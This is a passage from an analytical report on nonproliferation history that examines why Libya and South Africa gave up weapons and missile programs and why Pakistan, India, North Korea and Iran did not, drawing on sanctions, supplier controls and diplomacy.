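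The seized cargo was the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, so Libya already had many similar parts. The search also missed at least one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported the container to the IAEA. An expert familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a story carried by Business Recorder, that the parts inside had come from Turkey through Dubai.

Libyan officials told the British officer who confronted them that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The order did predate the talks, but Gaddafi's government had let it go ahead during six months of negotiations about giving up this kind of equipment.

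The seizure did not end Libya's evasions. During the October visit, the Libyan technicians seemed unsure who had authorised them to speak, and some apparently suspected that their loyalty to Gaddafi was being tested. To get answers, the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave. They went home knowing that the nuclear information was incomplete, and Libya admitted to the weapons program only after Kappes and his British counterpart had returned with more evidence. In London on 16 December, Libya's negotiators offered a draft statement that did not mention banned weapons, and it took them six hours to agree to name the weapons.

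### What moved Gaddafi

John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in September 2004 that the seizure had "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes this and similar claims by other officials. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, a senior American intelligence official had told reporters soon after the announcement that the seizure did not trigger the decision, because the talks had already been going on for some time.

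Officials also disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement launched in May 2003 under which governments help one another stop weapons cargo, deserved credit for stopping the ship. Bolton and Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, called the operation a success for the initiative. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, said in 2005 that it was "separate" and grew out of earlier work against Khan. Kappes has since told Tobey that the initiative made it possible to bring the ship into port. Wolf's account seems more plausible for the discovery of the cargo, which came from years of spying on Khan's network. The initiative may still have helped to secure German and Italian cooperation, although it gave neither government new legal powers.

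The seizure probably explains the October visit, though it cannot explain why Libya approached Britain in March. Libya had set no date for a visit before the seizure, and American and British experts arrived about two weeks after it. Losing the parts probably mattered less than being caught, since Libya had no rotors to put in them. The cargo also let the United States and Britain reveal what they knew without exposing their informants. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that Libya consistently admitted only what the other side already knew. If that is right, without the seizure Gaddafi might have offered his chemical weapons and missiles while keeping the centrifuges hidden.

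Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney gave much of the credit to the Iraq war. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came only days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But by the time Saddam was captured on 13 December, the second expert visit was over and Libya had admitted to the nuclear program. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that seeing Saddam pulled from his hiding place made Gaddafi hesitate, and that he agreed only after another call from the other side. Robert Joseph, who led the American delegation in London, sensed that the capture weighed on the Libyans. The threat of invasion may well have prompted the approach in March, since American troops had been gathering for months, but it cannot explain the talks of October 2001 or Libya's offers during the 1990s to discuss its nuclear program.

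Those earlier contacts fit the explanation that Libya disarmed because of sanctions and economic need. Libya needed foreign investment in its decaying oil industry, and its prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said that the weapons programs used up scarce resources for little military or political benefit. By 2003 the UN's Lockerbie sanctions no longer gave Libya much reason to disarm, because the Security Council had suspended them. The American sanctions still gave it a reason, because Washington had made ending the weapons programs a condition for lifting them.

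Easing the sanctions also had an effect that Western governments did not want. After April 1999, Libya ordered the L-2 centrifuges, imported most of its uranium hexafluoride and obtained the weapon design. A government steadily turning away from nuclear weapons is unlikely to have placed its largest orders then. Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary, attributed the renunciation to six or seven years of patient diplomacy, but for most of that time Libya was pursuing a bomb while it sought better relations with the West.

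Braut-Hegghammer's interviews help explain how it could do both. Officials who wanted to end Libya's isolation were competing with a more radical faction, parts of the military, and people who may have been profiting from the black-market purchases. These officials persuaded Gaddafi partly by promising an economic recovery. The seizure would have strengthened them by making it much harder to keep the program while improving relations.

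Gaddafi also had to believe that the United States would leave him in power. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that this belief changed more in 2003 than the size of the American threat did. Libya had found American threats credible since the 1986 bombing but had continued its weapons programs because it thought Washington wanted to remove Gaddafi whatever he did. Secrecy kept opponents of a deal out of the talks, and on 18 December Blair promised Gaddafi that London and Washington would respond positively to a clear statement. This argument explains Libya's last concessions better than it explains the first approach, which Libya made when it had very little reason to trust Washington.

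Gaddafi probably entered the talks because he wanted to end Libya's isolation, and intelligence about Khan's network then kept him from protecting the nuclear program. The program's slow progress also made it easier to give up. Suppliers' earlier refusals, the 1992 embargo and Libya's shortage of engineers had all slowed the program, but no single control had stopped it.

### Removing the equipment

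In late January 2004 the United States flew out the weapon documents, under IAEA seal after a difficult negotiation over who should hold them. By early March Libya had also sent its centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and conversion plant modules to the United States, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee took the equipment for storage and disposal. Russia took back 13 kg of fuel containing highly enriched uranium from the Tajura reactor. The uranium ore concentrate stayed in Libya under inspection.

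The IAEA then spent more than four years checking Libya's account. Libya let inspectors go wherever they asked, even beyond what its agreements required, but it had kept few records. It had also left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and disclosed them only after members of his network had told the IAEA. In September 2008 the agency reported that the issues it had raised were no longer outstanding. Its usual finding was that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase it uses when there is too little information to confirm a claim. This leaves some doubt about the program's history but much less about its end, because the equipment was gone.

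No Libyan government has resumed the program, so it meets the ten-year test for abandonment. The government that decided to give it up fell less than eight years later.

### The guarantee that Libya did not get

The United States restored diplomatic relations in June 2004 and lifted its trade sanctions that September. The European Union ended its trade embargo in October. Libya had also sought a security guarantee but did not get one. American and British negotiators hinted that their governments would sell Libya military equipment. Braut-Hegghammer could not establish exactly what they promised or how each side understood it.

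Many of the officials she interviewed already regretted the deal. They felt cheated because the economic benefits were smaller than expected, and humiliated by suggestions that Libya had disarmed out of fear. Gaddafi complained in 2009 that the world had not rewarded his country. Saif al-Islam told her that before the decision, one of his father's hardest worries was that disarming might make it easier for Western governments to support an uprising against him.

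An uprising began in February 2011. In March, after Gaddafi's forces moved against the rebels, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and Western aircraft began bombing his troops. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes that the 2003 agreement had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own. North Korean officials later cited both Gaddafi and Saddam to justify speeding up their weapons program.

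These statements show how the two governments wanted to defend their policies. They do not show how the governments chose them, because both would have had reason to publicise the comparison with Libya even if it had changed nothing in their plans. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall cannot be why it built them, but it could still have made North Korea less willing to trade them away.

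It is also doubtful that keeping the program would have saved Gaddafi. By the optimistic Libyan estimate, he could have had a bomb before the uprising, but he would have needed rotors, far more uranium hexafluoride and engineers able to use the weapon design. He would also have had to finish the work after the United States and Britain had discovered it. His fall is better evidence that a promise of improved relations may not protect a government that disarms. In November 2004, Gaddafi had already complained that Libya had received no security guarantees and said that other countries would not follow its example without compensation.

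## South Africa's ballistic missiles and space launcher

South Africa gave up a large rocket that had already flown, whereas Libya gave up centrifuges it had barely begun to assemble. South Africa also had more to lose than Argentina, whose Condor II never flew. South African engineers developed the rocket with Israeli help in the 1980s, both as a missile and as a satellite launcher. F. W. de Klerk's white minority government announced the end of the program in June 1993, ten months before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power. Mandela's government agreed with the United States in October 1994 on how to dismantle the program, and South Africa joined the MTCR in September 1995.

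### The RSA rockets and their Israeli origin

In the mid-1970s South Africa had little experience with large rocket motors, propellant or inertial guidance. UN arms embargoes over apartheid drove away most foreign suppliers, but Israel was still willing to sell. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Overview* describes a March 1975 South African military memo indicating that Israel had offered 500 km-range Jericho-1 missiles and that South Africa was interested in nuclear warheads for them. Shimon Peres, then Israel's defence minister, denied in 2010 that he had offered nuclear weapons. South Africa apparently decided to build its own missiles from Israeli designs instead of buying finished ones.

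Israel gave South Africa the drawings and the means to make the ten-ton solid-fuel motors of its Jericho-2 missile. Armscor, the state arms company, and its subsidiaries used them to develop the RSA series. The figures below come mostly from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Design Characteristics of South Africa's Ballistic Missiles and Rockets* (2011).

| Rocket | Type | Payload | Planned reach |
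|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-1 | Single-stage missile | 1,500 kg | 1,100 km |
| RSA-2 | Missile closely resembling the Jericho-2 | 1,500 kg | 1,900 km |
| RSA-3 | Three-stage launcher, also usable as a missile | About 340 kg | Low orbit |
| RSA-4 | Larger launcher that never left the design stage | 700 kg | 400 km orbit |

South Africa also smuggled in American equipment. *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks sensitive exports, reports that a Pennsylvania company sent the country more than $30 million in military-related goods between 1984 and 1988. The goods included gyroscopes and antennas for collecting data from missiles in flight. But a 1991 UN report found that Israel was the only source of officially licensed foreign missile technology. The program continued despite the embargoes, though they left it dependent on one government.

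### One rocket for two jobs

To put a satellite into low orbit, a rocket must give it a sideways speed of nearly 8 km per second. A missile with a range of 1,900 km needs only about half that speed, so engineers can use the lower stages of a launcher as a missile and add an upper stage to reach orbit. The first two stages of the RSA-3 used the same motor as Israel's Shavit space launcher. The RSA-3 also had a small third stage, which spun for stability, to put a satellite into orbit.

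Sokolski (1993), who took part in the later negotiations as a Pentagon official, argues in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* that a crew could reprogram a launcher within hours to fly at a target. That is true of the flight path, but a missile also needs a warhead light enough to carry and a shell that protects it during re-entry, and South Africa had not yet developed a lightweight nuclear warhead. His better argument is that production lines for launchers and long-range missiles are virtually identical, so inspectors could not rely on spotting a switch to missiles in time to stop it.

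South Africa wanted its rocket to serve as both a ballistic missile and a satellite launcher. In 1980 the government decided to develop a satellite to spy on neighbouring countries, and it chose to build its own launcher because of the country's isolation, according to Campbell (2019), in *Assessment of the potential for developing a micro-launcher industry in South Africa*. In 1987 Armscor told the cabinet that it could build a missile that would land within 300 yards of a target in Nairobi, about 2,500 km away. The program eventually cost about 5 billion rand and employed around 1,500 people at its peak.

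On 5 July 1989 a rocket took off from the Overberg test range, on South Africa's southern coast, and flew 1,450 km out to sea. Armscor called it a booster rocket. American intelligence officials thought its exhaust plume looked strikingly like that of the Jericho-2. A second flight followed in November 1990. The Federation of American Scientists says observers expected a third in the spring of 1991, but no one reported it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Visit of Air Force Base Swartkop, South Africa* (2025) instead counts three reported tests by the end of 1990.

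### The nuclear weapons that South Africa had already dismantled

South Africa built six nuclear weapons between the late 1970s and 1989. They were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and aircraft could carry them. De Klerk later told parliament that the government had never meant to use them offensively. If the situation in southern Africa became desperate, the government planned to reveal the weapons privately to the United States or another major power to persuade that country to intervene.

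De Klerk ordered a halt to the nuclear program in 1989, and South Africa took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones*. It kept the highly enriched uranium. The last Cuban troops left Angola in May 1991, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and de Klerk disclosed the former arsenal in March 1993.

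Without nuclear warheads, the long-range missile had lost its main military purpose. But the second test flight came more than a year after de Klerk took office, and rocket work continued until 1993, partly because the program's managers could still present the rocket as a satellite launcher.

### The 1991 sanctions and the loss of Israel

On 27 September 1991 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor for importing missile technology from Israel. They barred the company from receiving controlled American goods, winning American government contracts and exporting its products to the United States. Sokolski recalls that officials expected little reaction, since older sanctions against apartheid already restricted trade. But de Klerk telephoned President Bush within 48 hours to protest. The South African government may have taken the new sanctions so seriously because Bush had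 lifted many of the older ones in July, and the new ones would remain even if the rest were lifted.

Bush did not punish Israel for supplying the missile parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Won’t Be Punished for Its Missile Exports* reported that an Israeli government-affiliated company had shipped them to Armscor within the previous year, although Israel said it had decided in 1987 not to renew its military contracts with South Africa. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011), Washington instead threatened to cut Pentagon contracts with Israeli companies, and Israel promised to control its missile exports. In January 1992 Israel announced that it would no longer cooperate with South Africa on ballistic missiles.

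This probably hurt the program more than the sanctions on Armscor did, because it removed the main supplier. But South Africa had already learned to make large solid-fuel motors. In October 1992 Somchem, the company that made them, successfully fired one on a test stand.

### The attempt to sell satellite launches

Soon after de Klerk's call, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa gave up military missiles, controlled its exports and let inspectors check that its launcher was peaceful. Sokolski and other officials objected that inspections could not keep a launcher from being turned into a missile. They also thought the launcher would lose money. A study the Pentagon had commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation, found that the market was too small for a newcomer to recover its investment.

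The officials persuaded the administration to withdraw the offer. At talks in Cape Town, they said the United States would support South Africa's admission to the MTCR only if it abandoned the launcher. Over dinner, Foreign Minister Pik Botha asked what his country would get in return. Sokolski replied that ending the project would free as much as a billion dollars and more than 1,000 aerospace engineers. According to him, a member of parliament at the table complained that the government had promised the program would make money.

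After hearing the RAND analysis, the government said it would stop subsidising the launcher and told its managers to make it profitable. Houwteq, the main contractor, offered launches on the RSA-4 in a brochure available in the Encyclopedia Astronautica, though the rocket existed only on paper. The managers spent about a year looking for customers in Europe, with almost no success. In December 1992 a Russian organisation reportedly offered to launch nine South African satellites on a surplus SS-20 missile, so the RSA-4 faced competition even at home. Sokolski also reports that International Monetary Fund officials warned that new loans would be difficult to approve while the state funded the project.

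On 30 June 1993 the government announced it was abandoning the launcher and would not make long-range missiles. Botha gave commercial reasons, but also said the decision would "allay suspicions" that South Africa was still developing missiles.

### What ended when

Sources variously say that the program ended in 1992, 1993, 1994 or 1995, largely because different parts of it ended at different times.

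| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Missile cooperation with Israel ended |
| 30 June 1993 | The government announced the end of the launcher and long-range missile programs |
| From January 1994 | American-funded destruction of production and test facilities |
| Mid-1994 | Date that some sources give for the RSA-3's cancellation |
| 3 October 1994 | South Africa and the United States signed the agreement on ending the program |
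| 13 September 1995 | South Africa joined the MTCR |

The SA Communication Service's *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (1995) dates the government's announcement of the launcher's end to 30 June 1995. The year is almost certainly a misprint for 1993, because the same statement says South Africa applied for membership in December 1994, after it had begun following the regime's rules.

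The October 1994 documents committed South Africa to the MTCR's export guidelines and set out the steps for ending the launcher program. The US Department of State's *US and South Africa Sign Missile Non-Proliferation Agreement* (1994) adds that South Africa could temporarily import foreign rockets to launch satellites, if both sides agreed that this would not spread missile technology.

Workers cut the steel out of the pits where Somchem had cast large motors, then sealed the pits with concrete. Somchem also destroyed its stock of propellant and rocket casings. Houwteq dismantled its largest rockets and recovered technical files from its subcontractors, one of which returned "two or three cabinets full". In November 1994 the State Department committed $500,000 to removing the buildings at Rooi-Els, where engineers had fired large motors on test stands, and the site later became a nature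 reserve again. The Overberg range survived, as did one RSA-3, which is now in an air force museum near Pretoria. South Africa has not resumed the program, so it passes the ten-year test for abandonment.

### What Pretoria received

South Africa gave up its largest rockets, the equipment for making more, and its freedom to export missile technology without restrictions. In return, it mainly gained better access to Western markets and technology, much as Argentina had by giving up the Condor II. In June 1994 the United States raised South Africa's trading status to that of Hungary and the Czech Republic, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports*. The South African government also hoped that MTCR membership would lead to joint ventures between its defence companies and those of other members.

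The companies that had built the rockets waited longer to benefit. The State Department still banned American defence sales to Armscor because of a 1991 criminal case over smuggled American technology. The ban also covered Denel, the state company that had taken over most of Armscor's factories in 1992. Mandela spent two years trying to persuade Washington to drop the restrictions. Armscor pleaded no contest in February 1997, and it and a subsidiary paid fines totalling $1.5 million.

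Botha had also been right to worry about the workforce. In March 1994, sixteen former weapons scientists threatened to reveal secrets unless they received $1 million in unemployment benefits. Armscor obtained a court order against them, arguing that disclosures could endanger South Africa's admission to the MTCR.

### Money, American pressure and the coming election

There is good evidence that the launcher had little commercial future. Houwteq could not find customers, and its program to sell Earth observation satellites also failed in 1994. But it sought launch customers while the United States opposed the rocket and was sanctioning Armscor, so this was not a normal test of the market. The RAND study was also not entirely independent, since Sokolski had commissioned it and used it to argue for ending the program.

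The government stopped paying for the launcher because of poor sales, but that does not explain why it destroyed the factories. A company leaving an unprofitable business would normally try to sell its equipment and designs. The United States was particularly afraid that South Africa would do this, and demanded the destruction before it would support the country's membership in the MTCR.

Another claim is that the outgoing government did not want to leave the rocket to the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party. The timing fits, and *South Africa's space programme* (Gottschalk, 2010) also emphasises that Pretoria cancelled the program under American pressure before the first democratic election. But the clearest evidence comes from unnamed Western diplomats, who said in 1993 that Washington worried an ANC government might share missile technology with friends such as Libya or Cuba.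 Their account does not show that de Klerk acted out of the same fear.

Mandela's government could also have objected, but it signed the October 1994 agreement, completed the demolition and joined the MTCR. A 1996 defence white paper said that South Africa faced no immediate conventional military threat. The ANC may have inherited a program too damaged to revive easily, but there is little sign that it wanted a long-range missile.

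American pressure therefore seems to have been decisive, helped by the loss of the nuclear mission and the launcher's weak finances. Supplier controls had caused less delay than in Argentina. One of the diplomats thought in 1993 that South Africa was only about a year from perfecting a rocket that could carry a warhead more than 1,200 miles. He may have exaggerated the danger, but South Africa had flown its rocket successfully. Much of the evidence on the final negotiations is still unavailable. The Clinton Presidential Library's *South Africa's Space Launch Vehicle Program* (2019) lists about 667 pages of records on the talks, most closed for national security reasons.

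### Why Brazil kept its launcher

Brazil joined the MTCR in October 1995, a month after South Africa, without giving up its VLS satellite launcher, a four-stage solid-fuel rocket. *Missile Developments* (1994), a news digest in the *Nonproliferation Review*, reported that Russia would supply components and technical support for the launcher. That September, Brazil's Aeronautics and Space Institute expected it to be ready by late 1995 or early 1996 if there was enough money, according to *Missile Developments* (1995).

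South Africa's launcher and Brazil's VLS had much in common technically, and Brazil's armed forces had previously run the space program that included the VLS. The MTCR's guidelines say that they are not meant to impede national space programs unless those programs could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. The demand that South Africa give up its launcher came from the United States, which could block any new member because the MTCR admits members by consensus.

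Washington probably saw South Africa as a greater risk than Brazil because South Africa had built nuclear weapons and developed its launcher from a ballistic missile. Brazil had never built a bomb and had already given up two military missiles. South Africa was also unusually easy to pressure in 1993, when it needed foreign loans and was trying to end its isolation. One South African businessman complained that his country had been forced to cancel a civil space program and a planned joint venture with Brazil. South Africa has since returned to the idea of launching satellites while remaining in the MTCR. Space in Africa's *Building South Africa's Space Launch Capabilities* (2024) describes a proposed liquid-fuel rocket that would carry 200 kg into orbit from Overberg.

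## Programs that survived decades of controls: Pakistan, India, North Korea and Iran

Pakistan, India, North Korea and Iran all faced supplier controls for longer than South Africa, and none gave up its program. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, Pakistan tested its own weeks later, and North Korea has carried out six tests since 2006. Iran has never tested, but by June 2025 it held uranium that needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. If delay by itself tended to end programs, at least one of these four should have ended, because each had decades in which a new ruler, a debt crisis or a foreign offer could have changed the government's mind, and several such events did occur.

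### Pakistan and the other French plant

In March 1976, two months after South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant, France agreed to supply Pakistan with a larger one from the same company, SGN. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, had asked his scientists for a bomb in January 1972, a month after his country lost a war with India and lost the territory that became Bangladesh. India's 1974 nuclear test made the project more urgent.

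The United States tried methods like those it had used in Seoul. Kissinger offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he dropped the plant, but Bhutto refused. According to the Congressional Research Service, allies' plans to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil led Congress to pass several laws to slow nuclear trade and punish secret weapons programs. France then proposed redesigning the plant so it would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan rejected the change, and France stopped work in 1978, after SGN had handed over most of the drawings.

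By then Pakistan had another route to the bomb. A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and the next year took charge of an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Export controls covered complete centrifuges much better than their parts, so his buyers ordered the parts separately. They bought steel tubes from the Netherlands, vacuum valves from Switzerland, and inverters from Britain to supply the high-frequency current that keeps a rotor at a steady speed. When Britain restricted inverter exports, Pakistan bought the components, some of them through Canada, and assembled its own.

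By most accounts, Pakistan could build a bomb by the mid-1980s. There is no reliable estimate of how much sooner it would have had one if France had delivered the plant. Inspectors would have had access to the French plant, as they did to Pakistan's only power reactor, so Bhutto would have had to break his agreements to use either for weapons. Pakistan did not have an uninspected reactor for making plutonium until 1998. The cancellation therefore seems to have delayed the plutonium route by many years and the bomb itself by much less.

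South Korea had no second route ready when it lost its plant, and it depended on American troops and reactor loans. Pakistan had no such troops or loans to lose. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. Reagan wrote to Pakistan's ruler in 1984 asking him not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan went well beyond that, and the aid continued. President George H. W. Bush stopped it in October 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already make a weapon.

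Pakistan also had a change of ruler that might have ended the program. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in 1977 and had him hanged in 1979, but kept the bomb project. The elected governments that followed Zia's death in 1988 kept it too. They disagreed on most issues but agreed about India, so a change of government never produced the kind of shift that the waiting-time model counts.

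### India after 1974

India had tested a nuclear device before most of the controls existed, so suppliers could slow only its later work. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. In 1978, the United States passed a law barring nuclear exports to countries that did not allow inspection of all their nuclear sites. It then stopped supplying fuel for two reactors it had sold India at Tarapur. France agreed in 1982 to supply the fuel instead.

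Indian engineers finished the Rajasthan reactor themselves in 1981 and based a series of later reactors on its design. In 1985 they started Dhruva, a research reactor of their own that made plutonium for weapons outside any inspection. But without outside suppliers, India ran short of heavy water in the early 1980s, and by the mid-2000s it was so short of uranium that its power reactors were running far below capacity. The cut-off probably reduced India's electricity generation more than its weapons production.

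India waited 24 years between its first and second rounds of tests mainly for political reasons. Morarji Desai, prime minister from 1977 to 1979, opposed nuclear weapons on principle and promised not to test. His government was as good a chance to end the program as Menem's was in Argentina, but he left the laboratories and their plutonium intact, and Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980. In 1995 P. V. Narasimha Rao's government prepared a test but called it off after American satellites spotted the work. The government that tested in 1998 hid its preparations better.

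Controls had their clearest effect on India's space program. In January 1991 India ordered cryogenic rocket engines from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other propellants. India wanted one for the upper stage of a launcher for heavy satellites. The United States objected that the sale broke the MTCR's rules, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines without the technology.

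India's own cryogenic stage failed on its first flight in 2010 and worked in January 2014, more than twenty years after the sanctions. Liquid hydrogen is unsuitable for missiles that must be kept fuelled and ready to fire, because it boils at −253 °C. India's Agni missiles used solid propellant, and their first stage came from an Indian satellite launcher that had flown in 1980. India first tested an Agni in 1989, stopped after 1994 under American pressure, and resumed in 1999. By April 2012 it had flown one with a range of about 5,000 km, nearly two years before its cryogenic stage worked. The delay in engine work therefore did little to slow the missiles, while diplomatic pressure set them back by about five years.

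The suppliers eventually gave up on isolating India. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main objection to the American nuclear agreement with India was that it seemed to legitimise India's weapons without significantly limiting its arsenal. India joined the MTCR in 2016 with all its missiles, whereas South Africa had destroyed a satellite launcher to join. By then Washington wanted India as a partner against China. A government has good reason to wait if it expects suppliers to change their minds, as they did with India.

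### North Korea's old designs and new customers

North Korea avoided many controls by choosing technology that suppliers no longer guarded. Its reactor at Yongbyon, which started in 1986, resembles one that Britain built in the 1950s and described in published papers. It burns natural uranium and uses graphite instead of heavy water, and North Korea could produce both the uranium and the graphite itself.

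North Korea's missiles also began with an old design. Around 1980 Egypt supplied a few Soviet Scud-B missiles, which have a range of about 300 km. North Korean engineers took them apart and tested copies in 1984, three years before the MTCR began. Some Western missile engineers doubt that copying alone could have worked so quickly and suspect direct Soviet help. North Korea then sold about 100 missiles to Iran during the Iran-Iraq War, and in 1993 it tested the Nodong, a larger missile that could reach Japan. Pakistan and Iran bought Nodongs and renamed them. North Korea was not a member of the MTCR and needed foreign currency, so it had a strong incentive to sell missiles that members refused to sell. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2012 that the MTCR had been unable to stop missile development in North Korea or Iran, though it had probably helped to block several other programs.

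A negotiated freeze achieved more than the export controls. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to shut the Yongbyon reactor and stop building two much larger ones. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. During the eight-year freeze, inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

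The freeze collapsed because North Korea had also been buying centrifuge technology from Khan. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret enrichment program, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze still halted plutonium production for eight years and permanently reduced the supply, because North Korea never finished two larger reactors that would have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Critics argue that the freeze rewarded North Korea for switching from plutonium to enriched uranium.

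After the 2006 test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017 they banned its exports of coal, iron ore and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil. North Korea evaded the sanctions by transferring cargo between ships at sea and by stealing cryptocurrency. China, its main trading partner, enforced them unevenly. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations. Nobody can say with confidence how long the sanctions delayed the weapons program, but North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, when the sanctions were close to their strictest.

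North Korea changed leaders in 1994 and 2011, which might have offered a chance to end the program, but each time power passed from father to son. The country had no elections, no open opposition that could adopt a different policy, and no American protection to lose. Kim Jong Un met President Trump in 2018 and 2019 but would not give up the whole program for sanctions relief.

North Korea was still expanding its program in November 2026. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November that builders had begun another extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and completed the exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists two further suspected enrichment sites, at Kangson and Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running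 every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Grossi also said that the old reactor was probably still operating and that a newer light-water reactor had been running since April, according to UA.News' *North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment plant* (2026).

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public information, so it can observe buildings much better than it can count centrifuges. Even so, Grossi said earlier in the year that the evidence pointed to "a very serious increase" in North Korea's ability to produce weapons, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). Kim Jong-un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, has called the country's nuclear status "absolute". Kim Jong-un has said he could return to talks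 if the United States accepted that status, but the talks would then be about the size of the arsenal.

### Iran's centrifuges and the halt of 2003

Iran's 1979 revolution ended Western involvement in its nuclear program. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from Khan's network in 1987, during its war with Iraq, and a second set of designs and components in the mid-1990s. In 1997, China cancelled the sale of a plant for converting uranium into gas under American pressure, but Iran kept the plans and built the plant itself at Isfahan. Iran bought high-strength steel, carbon fibre, vacuum pumps and pressure gauges through front companies, often by way of Dubai or China.

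Iran first enriched uranium in a linked group of centrifuges in April 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase from Khan. Pakistan had taken only a few years to reach a similar point. Controls explain part of the difference, but Iran's early centrifuges also broke down often, and it suspended enrichment by agreement for part of that time. An opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. CNN's *Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) dates that agreement to November 2003 and Iran's return to uranium conversion to August 2005.

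Iran stopped its organised work on a warhead in late 2003. American intelligence agencies reached that conclusion in 2007, and the IAEA largely agreed in 2015, although it found that some related studies had continued until 2009. The exposure of Iran's nuclear programme and the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq both came just before the halt, so either could explain it. On its own, the warhead project might pass the ten-year test for abandonment. But Iran kept developing enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb, so its leaders had moved towards latency, the ability to build a bomb later if they chose to.

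The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006 and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, when voters elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to get the sanctions lifted. His election created a political opening that led to an agreement with six world powers in July 2015. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for fifteen years. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

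The 2015 agreement limited Iran's program without ending it, and the limits depended on sanctions relief that another government could withdraw. Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the IAEA can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has.

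The jump to 60% mattered because, by a standard calculation, reaching that level takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and most of the work of enrichment goes into removing the uranium-238. At 60%, only two atoms of it remain for every three of uranium-235. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at this level. That stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's measure for a first weapon. This explains Grossi's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025).

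### Iran after two rounds of strikes

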